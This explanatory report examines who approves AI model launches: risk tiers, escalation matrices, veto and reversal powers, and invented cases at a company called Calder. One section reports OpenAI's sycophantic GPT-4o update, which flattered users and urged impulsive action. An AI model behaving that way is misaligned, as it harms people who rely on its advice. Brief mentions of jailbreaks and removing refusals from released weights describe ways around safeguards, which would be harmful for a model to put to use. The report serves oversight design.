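# Who approves the launch of an AI model: decision authority by risk level and the independence of approvers

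## How an AI model reaches launch, and where approval comes in

An AI developer launches a model when it makes the model available to users. It can offer the model through a chat application or an interface that other companies' software can call, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The industry also calls this deployment, and uses "internal deployment" when only the developer's own staff use the model. After training, the developer tests the model, adds protections and documents the remaining dangers, and then someone must approve the public release. Since 2023, many of the larger developers have described this sequence in public documents generally called safety frameworks.

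### From a trained model to a public release

A developer knows only roughly what a newly trained model can do, so the launch process starts with capability tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives one of the fuller public descriptions. Before the first general release of a new frontier model (one near or beyond the company's best so far), Google's AI laboratory tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, because outsiders will do the same once they have access. Later versions get a lighter check, and the laboratory repeats the full assessment only if a version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's earlier reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

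OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, specifies in advance which scores on such tests count as signs that a model may have become dangerous. A low score helps rule out the danger, but a high score does not prove it, so OpenAI then looks at other evidence from experts who attack the model by hand, consultations, and slower tests by outside firms. It also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

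The results determine the model's risk tier, which sets the safeguards and approvals the model needs. A capability threshold is the defined ability that moves a model from one tier to the next. OpenAI, for example, has three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the first tier offers help equivalent to public resources, or technical assistance with known methods of attack. A model in the second tier removes the bottlenecks that keep small groups from scaling up their operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third tier, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or can plan and execute a new kind of attack from a general goal. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, a lower set of "Tracked Capability Levels"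 for harm that is significant but not severe. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that a model does not reach a critical level unnoticed between rounds of testing.

Even when the definitions are exact, people still have to judge whether a model meets them. OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgement based on all the evidence, and Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If a higher tier brings in more senior approvers, whoever assigns the tier also decides, in effect, who approves the launch.

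The developer next applies safeguards, which are measures that lower the model's risk. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, suspend accounts, check users' identities or pay outsiders to report weaknesses. It can also protect the weights against theft, since a thief may be able to remove the refusals. Restricting access is also a safeguard, because a trial with a few trusted partners carries less risk than a release to everyone. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older of the company's two frameworks, a model that reaches the highest threshold needs safeguards even during development, whatever the plans for its launch.

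The developer's staff then describe the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these steps, in a report for whoever takes the decision. At Google DeepMind the assessment may cover how well the safeguards withstand attack, how wide the release will be, and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before. For a model that has reached a critical level, the staff must add a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. They may also consider what other companies already offer. If a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, one more such model adds little risk. This is a reasonable way to estimate added harm, but it also means that a careless rival can make a launch easier to approve without any change in the model itself.

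Evaluation alone cannot settle whether a developer may release a model, should restrict it to a few users or must delay it, as Samadi (2026) points out in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*. Somebody with authority has to decide whether to accept the residual risk. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of its levels only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable. The company does not name that function, and its twenty-page framework describes the governance structure in one paragraph.

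Developers monitor a model after launch because users find uses and weaknesses that the testers missed, and further training can change what the model can do. OpenAI records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and at least every six months it considers whether to update the report on its most capable models. Google DeepMind sends material changes to a safety case back to its governance function for review. An approval is based on the evidence available when it was given, so a developer may have to reconsider it later.

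Approval could also be required before a developer's own staff use a model. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that a developer that could not stop its model from helping with biological weapons should keep the model even from its own staff. Google DeepMind is more permissive. For misuse risks, it requires a review of residual risk only before external release, reasoning that background checks and access restrictions deal with misuse by employees. It does require the review before high-risk internal use of models that can speed up AI research or might evade human control. The distinction is sensible, because a background check on an employee does nothing about a model that misbehaves on its own. But a developer that requires approval only for public launch will have no approver in place during the months when its staff are already using the model.

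### The people around the decision

Five parties usually have some part in a launch. What follows is how their positions tend to pull them, and individuals often behave otherwise.

The product team builds the service around the model and is responsible for its success. It wants a firm date because marketing, customers and computing capacity all depend on one. The losses from a delay are visible immediately, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and, if the safeguards work, never seen. The safety team runs or commissions the tests and writes the reports. It wants a written record of its advice and, above all, time, which is the first thing a launch schedule squeezes. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes earlier reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Such reports show that there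 is pressure to shorten reviews, though not that any particular review was too short.

The chief executive is answerable for revenue and keeping up with competitors as much as for a disaster, and has to weigh these against each other. The board of directors oversees the chief executive. Its members are less tied to the launch date and have more reason to think about the company's long-term position and legal duties, but they depend on management for most of what they know and may hear of a problem late. Outside evaluators, such as specialist testing firms and government institutes, want early access to the model, enough time with it and freedom to report what they find, but they seldom have a vote on the launch. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts, including to help its advisory group assess a proposed launch, so the company is free to proceed without that input.

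### The escalation matrix

A developer needs a way to settle who decides when these interests conflict. An escalation matrix is a table, fixed in advance, that lists who recommends, who decides and who can refuse a launch at each level of risk. The following example is invented and simpler than one a large company would use.

| Risk tier | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
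| Lower: the model has crossed no capability threshold | Product team, with the safety team's test results | Head of product | Head of safety |
| Higher: the model has crossed a capability threshold | Safety review group, with a report on residual risk | Chief executive | Safety committee of the board |

Suppose the company improves a model that writes software, and tests turn up nothing new. The first row applies, and two managers can decide in an afternoon. Some months later, after more training, the same model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so the second row applies. The review group must set out the residual risk in writing, the head of product no longer decides, and a board committee can stop the launch but cannot order one. Under this arrangement, the company's most senior people spend time only on the cases that seem to need it, and an engineer who finds something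 alarming knows whom to tell.

The same table would be worth much less if the company drew it up in the week of the launch. By then the company knows the date, may have announced it, and knows which colleagues have doubts, so it can choose an approver who will give the answer it wants. People who write the rule a year earlier do not know which product it will delay or whose bonus it will reduce, so they have less reason to bias it. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies under the code still choose how much risk they accept, but they must set their criteria beforehand, so they cannot loosen them just before a launch decision. The same argument applies to the choice of approver, perhaps with more force, because a change of approver is easier to pass off as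 routine administration.

Policies that set rules in advance can include exceptions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, allowed for one when it first proposed such policies. A developer could keep building more powerful models past its own limits if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable danger and it had exhausted other means of preventing it. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities openly that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI has kept a similar option. According to The Decoder, it may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. A conditional exception is better than a quiet change of plan because somebody has to invoke it and give reasons. How much better depends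 on whether anyone else can check the conditions.

### From company frameworks to the Seoul commitments

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal in September 2023, and the first company policy of this kind appeared the same month. The proposal had five parts: limits on dangerous abilities, protections, tests, a planned response when a model passed the limits, and accountability. Under accountability, METR said that a company should not change its rules in a rushed or opaque way. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) records that ministers had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before an international summit that November. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December. According to AGORA's summary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), this framework created the advisory group that reviews OpenAI's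 launches.

Governments then asked a larger group for the same thing. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the second paragraph, the companies undertake to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In the fourth, they promise to go ahead only if they assess that the residual risk stays below those thresholds,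 and in the extreme not to develop or deploy the model at all. In the sixth, they promise to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

By December 2025, four more companies had signed and twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks addressed accountability in some form, but only nine included conditions for halting a deployment. METR's accountability count includes intentions to set up oversight, which a company can have without giving anyone the power to stop a launch. An earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, had run into this difficulty when assessing which companies already complied with each paragraph. It marked the sixth "too meta to evaluate"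 and expressed regret that the text did not cover internal deployment.

The complaint about the sixth paragraph is fair. A company could satisfy that paragraph with a chief executive who decides alone after hearing whatever advice he likes, or with a board committee that can block any model above a certain tier. Both companies would have assigned roles and responsibilities, but they might behave very differently when the product team is ready to launch and the safety team is not. To tell them apart, one has to ask who decides, whether the people whose agreement the rule requires can actually refuse, and what happens if they have not decided by the launch date. The invented table above has no column for that last case, so the company would have to settle under pressure whether the launch waits or goes ahead.

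## Advice, approval, veto and reversal: four different powers over a launch

A rule that "the safety committee reviews every launch" doesn't specify what the committee can do if it finds a problem. The committee might be able to advise against the launch, withhold a required approval, stop the launch by objecting, or reverse the launch decision afterwards. A company can grant some of these powers without the others.

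### What each power allows

An adviser can make a recommendation about a launch, which the decision-maker is free to reject. The company may make the advice harder to dismiss by requiring the decision-maker to wait for it or answer it in writing, but the decision-maker can still launch.

Approval authority is the power to give the consent a launch requires. An approver who withholds consent stops the launch, so every required approver also has a veto, the power to stop a launch that others want. A person or body can also hold a veto without approval authority, as the board's safety committee does in the invented table above. The two powers differ most when the holder says nothing. A launch that needs approval waits for the approver's decision, whereas a launch subject only to a veto goes ahead unless the veto holder objects in time.

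The power of reversal is the power to undo an earlier decision. Its holder can cancel a planned launch or, if the model is already out, order its withdrawal. A higher authority can also reverse a refusal, which is called an override. If the chief executive can override the safety committee at will, the committee can delay a launch and record its objection, but it cannot prevent the launch.

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) offers an economic explanation for dividing powers in this way. It argues that organisations whose decision-makers do not bear the financial risk of their decisions survive partly because they separate starting and carrying out a decision from ratifying and monitoring it. On this view, the product team may propose and run a launch, but somebody else should approve it and monitor the results. The paper deals with investors' money, but a bad launch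 can also harm people with no stake in the company. This strengthens the case for separation, although those people have no contract through which to demand it.

Companies also need to say whether two people decide together or one decides after listening to the other. Suppose the head of product may launch a model "in consultation with" the head of safety. This could mean joint approval, where either of them can stop the launch, or sole approval after consultation, where the head of product must ask for the head of safety's view but may then do as she likes. The two arrangements produce the same result whenever the managers agree, so a company with a vaguely worded rule could go for years without finding out which one it has. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework clearly gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, "informed by" the advisory group's recommendations.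 This is sole approval after consultation, so the group cannot block a launch.

### When the review is unfinished on launch day

The default rule determines what happens if the required body has not decided in time. Suppose a company has announced a model launch for nine o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Its rules require a review group to decide whether the model reliably refuses to help people with cyberattacks. On the Friday before, a tester gets past the refusals by rewording a request in an odd way, and nobody knows whether this was a fluke. The full tests will take until Thursday, and by Tuesday morning the group has not decided.

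Under "silence means wait", the company does not launch on Tuesday. The head of product can ask the group to hurry, propose a trial with a few trusted customers or, if the rules allow it, ask a higher authority to go ahead without the group. A named person would then have to take responsibility for that decision. On Thursday, the tests show that the rewording works about one time in five. The engineers fix the problem, and the model comes out a week late, which loses the company some sales and embarrasses it. If the Friday result had been a fluke, the company would have waited two days unnecessarily.

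Under "silence means go", the model launches at nine. The tests give the same result on Thursday, but by then the public has had the model for two days and customers have begun to build on it. Nobody has broken a rule, but the group now has to persuade someone to withdraw or restrict a working product. To prevent the launch, the group would have had to refuse on Monday because of one strange result, and few reviewers would want to defend that refusal to colleagues who had worked towards the date for months.

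The default rule therefore determines who bears the consequences of not knowing. If silence means go, the product team can gain by handing over its documents late, and if silence means wait, a reviewer can block a launch by doing nothing, without giving a reason. Waiting is still the better default for a model that might be dangerous, but the company should guard against stalling, for example by setting a deadline after which the question passes to a more senior body. The launch would stay on hold until that body answers.

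### What a power of reversal cannot do

Suppose a board can reverse any launch decision, but management does not have to tell it about launches in advance. If the directors first learn of a release when it happens, they cannot prevent it. By acting quickly, they can only shorten the time the public has the model, which lasts until they notice a problem, meet and decide to withdraw it, and the engineers remove it.

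Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its safety committee can demand reports, but the framework sets no deadline before a launch by which the board must know about it. If the board received the report on residual risk ten days before each launch, it could reverse the decision before it took effect, and its power would come close to a veto. OpenAI may well inform its directors in practice. The rule may also change, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

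Even a fully informed board will tolerate worse flaws after a launch than before one, because withdrawal is expensive. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses the term "contingent delegation" for an arrangement in which a subordinate needs no prior approval but a superior may step in later at a cost. In the paper's model, the superior lets a poor choice stand unless the loss from it exceeds the cost of reversing it. Suppose that a minor flaw in an AI model would cost the company 10, a serious flaw would cost 100, and withdrawing the model would cost 40. If delaying the launch cost almost nothing, a board that knew of either flaw beforehand would stop the launch. After the launch, the same board with the same evidence would withdraw the model only for the serious flaw.

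These costs also exclude losses to people outside the company. If the minor flaw cost the company 10 and the public 200, a board that counted only the company's losses would still leave the model in place.

If the company publishes the model's weights, nobody can reverse the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers cannot recall such models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration points out that a sharing platform such as Hugging Face can take the weights down, but anyone who has already downloaded them can pass them on. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that once the weights were out, a determined attacker could train away the refusals and the company could not add protections or revoke access. A board that can only reverse launches therefore has some control over a model that runs on the company's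 own servers, but none over a release of weights. Anyone who is meant to be able to stop a release of weights needs the power to do so beforehand.

### How a board with the last word ends up ratifying

A board could have notice, a vote and a default rule in its favour, and still approve whatever management proposes. Aghion and Tirole explain why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information.

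In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Investigating takes effort. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because she might do worse by choosing blindly. His favourite is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

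*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The first term covers the cases in which she really decides, and the second covers those in which she has formal authority but he has real authority.

If a board understands only one launch in ten and management always investigates successfully, *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 1. The board votes on all ten launches, but management in effect decides nine of them. If α is 0.8, the board can expect 0.82*B*, compared with *B* if it investigated everything successfully. That difference may well be too small to justify the extra investigation. Directors who approve what they do not fully understand may be using their time sensibly, at least from their own point of view.

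In the model, a board also has more to gain from investigating, and so looks harder, when the stakes are higher, when its interests differ more from management's, and when management is less likely to know the answer. Overload and urgency reduce scrutiny. A superior with too many decisions to make cannot learn much about any of them. To show the effect of urgency, Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will be obsolete after a certain time, so that each day of checking loses a day of sales. The shorter that time, the more cursory the check, and a superior who trusts her subordinate enough will not check at all. An AI model that a competitor may overtake within months fits this description rather well.

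Timing also gives the subordinate an advantage. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved are usually forced to accept it. They suggest that a subordinate may gain by waiting to propose a project his superior would dislike, although the delay could make her suspicious. He may also withhold information from her if their interests differ enough that he would lose more from being overruled than he would gain from her being well informed. Giving a board the final decision can therefore reduce the information it receives.

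An uninformed superior in the model always accepts the proposal because, by assumption, it never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. That assumption can fail for AI because a dangerous launch can leave everyone worse off. Suppose that 95 launches in 100 bring a benefit of 10 each and the other five cause a loss of 100 each. A board that cannot tell them apart still gains by approving them all, since the benefits total 950 and the losses 500. If each bad launch instead causes a loss of 300, the losses total 1,500, and the board should refuse a launch unless management can show that it is one of the good ones.

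Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that when some projects would harm the superior and the subordinate's information can be verified, even an uninformed superior can use her formal authority to make him prove that his proposal would not harm her. A board can do this by asking for test results that someone else can check and declining to vote until they arrive. The tactic depends on what happens if the board doesn't vote, because management has little reason to produce the evidence if the launch goes ahead anyway.

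A second approver may help less than one would expect. Several superiors who want the same thing may each leave the investigation to the others. If they want different things and each has a veto, they have more reason to inform themselves, but in a more collegial body a clever subordinate may play them off against one another. (Whether two approvers make fewer mistakes than one is a separate question, which depends on how far their errors coincide.)

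All this is theory, and real authority is hard to measure. The number of times a board overrules management is an unreliable measure because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, subordinates drop proposals they expect to be rejected. If a board has never refused a launch, it may approve everything it is given, or managers may withhold launches they expect it to refuse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

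A 2025 launch at OpenAI illustrates both advice and reversal. In late April, the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal limiting sycophancy.

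Before the launch, the company ran automated tests, safety evaluations and trials of the new version with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, an exercise known internally as a "vibe check". The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. But some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it.

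OpenAI then had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found the version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement, since users had returned to it more often. The accounts conflict on how specific the warning was. OpenAI knew its own process directly but had an obvious interest in describing the warning as vague, so its version should not settle the matter. In both accounts, the testers could only advise, and whoever made the decision could favour the trial results.

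The testers' information also put them at a disadvantage. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which works only as a suggestion. A manager could check the user ratings but not a colleague's feeling that something was off. In this case the feeling was the better evidence, because neither the automated tests nor the user trials had been designed to detect the problem.

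Reversal worked fairly well, since the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the sycophantic model for several days. OpenAI acknowledged that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and the rollback didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice over the weekend. According to The Decoder, the restored version also had sycophancy problems.

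OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to how the company collected and used feedback. A later, fuller account also covered the launch decision. Until then, the safety evaluations that could block a launch had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used tests for problems such as hallucination (inventing facts) and deception more to track progress. It now promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.

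That is an improvement, because a tester's unease now counts as a reason to stop a launch. But OpenAI did not say who would give the new approval or whether the testers could withhold it themselves. If they cannot, they are still advisers, and a manager who gives more weight to the metrics can again launch over their objections.

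## Risk levels and triggers: what sends a decision to a higher authority

A trigger is a fact or event, written down in advance, that moves a launch decision to a more senior approver. The choice of triggers largely determines which launches senior approvers see. If the only triggers were dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons or break into computers, an update like OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o would stay with whoever normally approves updates, because its problem was flattery.

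### What can move a decision upwards

Most company frameworks start with capability thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the frameworks typically also set a standard that the model must meet for release once its safeguards are in place. The decision can go to a more senior approver if the model gains a dangerous ability, and to an even more senior one if the safeguards fall short of the standard.

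Developers use these thresholds differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a literature review, contrasts companies that treat a threshold as a tripwire, leading to "do not release" or "stop development", with companies that treat it as a step on a ladder, where each step requires particular safeguards. A tripwire leaves approvers to decide only whether the model has crossed it, while a ladder also requires them to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, so the matrix must specify who makes that decision.

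Failure to rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold is a better trigger for escalation than proof that it has. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of the two capability thresholds (High and Critical) in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet it. A rule covering only confirmed crossings would have left Astra at the lower level for those two weeks.

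Safeguards can also fail after the developer has approved them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, gives the example of a new jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals. The model's capabilities have not changed, but the risk has grown. If the risk now falls into a higher tier, the developer should add protections to bring it back down.

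A model can also become riskier because people can do more with it. Fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) can weaken refusals. Tools let the model act on other computer systems, and publishing the weights puts it beyond the developer's control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, lists further training, extra tools, more computing power during use and new integrations among the changes that can undermine a developer's reasons for accepting the risk. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must complete a new full assessment before the changed model reaches the market. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar internal principle, under which a model needs one safety review to move from sealed research environments to use by staff and another to move from staff to the public. Reviewers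 judge the protections against the model's access as well as its abilities.

A new class of user or partner should also be a trigger, even if the model's test scores have not changed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises existing thresholds for specifying what developers must do as capability rises but saying little about who downstream may obtain that capability. Suppose a company approves a model for vetted security firms, and a reseller then offers to sell it to anyone with a credit card, a group of customers the approver never considered.

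Disagreement among reviewers is a useful trigger because it needs no test. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that before a rocket launch, the controller asks every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A disagreement trigger is milder, since an objection sends the decision to a higher authority without settling it. It would have suited the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o. People might object to everything, but asking for a paragraph of written reasons should discourage most idle objections.

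### Who assigns the level

Suppose ten of a company's launches in a year are dangerous enough to need review by the board's safety committee, and the committee would stop all ten. If the product team classes four of them as minor updates, the committee can stop at most six. More generally, the chance that the committee stops a dangerous launch is *c* × *s*, where *c* is the chance that someone classifies the launch correctly and *s* is the chance that the committee then stops it. If *c* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.9, the result is 0.54. Raising *s* to 1 would increase it only to 0.60, while raising *c* to 0.9 would increase it to 0.81.

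Risk can be misclassified without anyone lying, because people have to choose which tests to run and which earlier version to compare the model with, and judge whether a recent incident was minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want companies to record the earlier ones that made it inevitable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that people may also deliberately game categories to reduce their regulatory burden. General-purpose models make this easier because they do not fit neatly into any one category.

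The European code requires measurable risk tiers, but these help only if outsiders can reproduce the developer's measurements. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

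Caputo and colleagues think companies are well placed to assess their own models because they have the expertise and are closest to the technology. But they expect competition to tempt companies to cut corners, most of all on the most capable systems, which are also the riskiest. Outside auditors and government mandates would reduce the problem without solving it. Inside a company, a reasonable compromise is to have the product team describe the change and a small body outside that team's chain of command assign the risk level. Anyone should be able to ask for a higher level, but only that body should be able to lower it, and it should give its reasons in writing.

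The company also has to decide whether to count safeguards when it assigns the risk level. Caputo and colleagues allow some safeguards to move a system into a lower tier, which makes sense for deciding what further protection it needs but is a bad way to choose the approver. The product team could avoid a senior review by promising a safeguard, even though the review's main purpose was to check whether that safeguard worked. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, before safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. The inherent risk should determine who approves the launch, and that person should consider the residual risk when deciding whether to approve it.

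When the right level is in doubt, a company can assume the higher one. In *OpenAI*, a brief Bloomberg report, Coulton (2025) described the company as assuming that its new models could pose a "high" risk. Assuming the higher level gives the product team a reason to finish the tests, whereas assuming the lower one would reward it for leaving them unfinished. But it also means that senior people spend time on harmless launches. If *C* is the cost of an unnecessary senior review and *L* is the average extra loss when a dangerous launch gets only a junior one, the higher level is worth assuming whenever the chance of danger exceeds *C*/*L*. If a review costs $200,000 and the loss is $20 million, that threshold is 1%. Nobody knows *L* precisely, but for severe risks it is probably large enough to justify a good deal of caution.

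Alternatively, a named body can decide which rule applies. It can look at the details and spare the board unnecessary work, but its rulings take time, and the people waiting for them will put it under pressure. Without such a body, people may end up arguing about scope after the launch, as they did over whether GPT-4 Turbo was exempt from review. The two methods work well together if the higher level applies until the named body has ruled.

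Because measurements are uncertain, thresholds need a safety margin, so that a model just below a threshold is treated as having reached it. Caputo and colleagues propose matching the margin to the likely measurement error and making it larger in the higher tiers. Under the European code, the margin should also allow for later improvements in the model and for people getting around its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often leave margins out.

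### A complete matrix for an invented developer

The following matrix is an illustration for Calder, an invented company that sells access to its models and sometimes publishes weights. A scope panel of three people, from the safety, security and legal departments, assigns the risk level.

| Level and trigger | Who recommends | Who decides | Whose refusal stands | Time limit | Default rule | Record kept |
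|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor update: no material change in abilities, tools, users or safeguards | Product team | Head of product | Safety reviewer assigned to the product | 2 working days | Goes ahead if the reviewer has not objected | What changed, test results, who assigned the level |
| 2. New conditions: a more capable model below every threshold, fine-tuning, a new tool, a new class of user or partner, or a reviewer's written objection | Safety team | Heads of product and safety, jointly | Either head | 10 working days | Launch waits; decision moves to level 3 | Tests of the changed version, objections and answers |
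| 3. Serious risk: a capability threshold crossed or not ruled out, a safeguard that fails its test, or any release of weights | Review group of five | Chief executive | Safety committee of the board | 20 working days | Launch waits; safety committee takes over the decision | Safety case, each reviewer's view, chief executive's reasons |
| 4. Highest threshold crossed or not ruled out | Review group, with an outside evaluator's report | Full board | Safety committee of the board | None; directors get the evidence 15 working days before voting | Launch waits | As level 3, plus the outside report, named votes and conditions for withdrawal |

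If a launch meets several triggers, the highest level applies. At levels 1 and 2, the launch's sponsor may appeal a refusal to the next level up but may not ignore it. The safety committee's refusal is final until the evidence changes. A level 3 launch cannot go ahead until the committee has said whether it objects.

Level 1 is the only level at which an update can launch without explicit approval, as long as no one objects. Calder makes several such updates a week on its own servers and can undo one within an hour, so requiring a signature for each would achieve little. Level 1 is also where it is easiest to hide something, so every month the scope panel re-examines a random 10% of level 1 forms.

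The records follow a proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Each should state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand and with what argument, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what eventually happened. Calder completes everything except the outcome before the launch. If it recorded objections afterwards, the record would show that somebody had listened to them, but not that they could have changed the decision.

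### Three launches at Calder

In the first case, Calder wants to let customers fine-tune a model that it approved in the spring. The product team submits a level 1 form, reasoning that the model is the same and its test results still hold. The scope panel raises the decision to level 2 because customers will be changing the model after the tests, and the matrix lists fine-tuning at that level. The safety team then trains a copy on 200 ordinary business letters and finds that it answers 30 out of 100 dangerous requests, up from two. Because a safeguard has failed its test, the decision moves to level 3.

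The engineers then retest every customer's version and block any that answers more than three of the requests. The decision stays at level 3 because someone senior should check that this fix works. The chief executive approves the launch, the safety committee doesn't object, and the feature comes out five weeks after the original request, rather than the two days it would have taken if the product team's form had stood.

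The second case is a new model with an inconclusive biology evaluation. Calder's threshold is a score of 60 out of 100 on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Repeated runs vary by about four points, so the company uses a margin of five and treats any score of 55 or more as failing to rule out the ability. The model scores 57. In a trial with volunteers, five of the 12 people using the model complete a harmless laboratory planning task, compared with three of the 12 using a search engine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The head of product points out that 57 is less than 60, but the decision still goes to level 3.

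Three members of the review group recommend launching with the safeguards Calder requires for a model past the threshold. The other two want a larger trial, which would take eight weeks. The chief executive sides with the majority. The safety committee then asks whether anyone has tested the safeguards in languages other than English. Nobody has, so the committee refuses to approve the launch until that testing is done, which takes three weeks. Calder runs the larger trial anyway, and it finds no sign that the model gives dangerous help.

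The committee could not have known that the delay would later look wasteful. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge such a decision by whether people disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warnings in writing. They warn that judging surgeons by outcomes alone, for example, leads some to keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

In the third case, a telephone company asks to try the same model with 2,000 customers in one country for a month, while the biology question is still open. This is a launch because people outside Calder would be using the model, even though Calder's product manager calls it an experiment. It belongs at level 3 because the model's biology result is unresolved. The trial's small size lowers the risk and is a good argument for approving it, but the level 3 approver still needs to make that decision, since a single user could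 misuse the model and send its answer to another country.

The chief executive might reasonably approve the trial with identity checks, close monitoring and a switch that lets Calder cut off the service. Calder should also get the telephone company's written agreement to wait for approval, because a partner that already has access could start on its own. If Calder had already resolved the biology question and approved the model for general release, only the new kind of partner would need a decision, and the heads of product and safety could probably make that decision at level 2 within days.

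### Where a matrix breaks down

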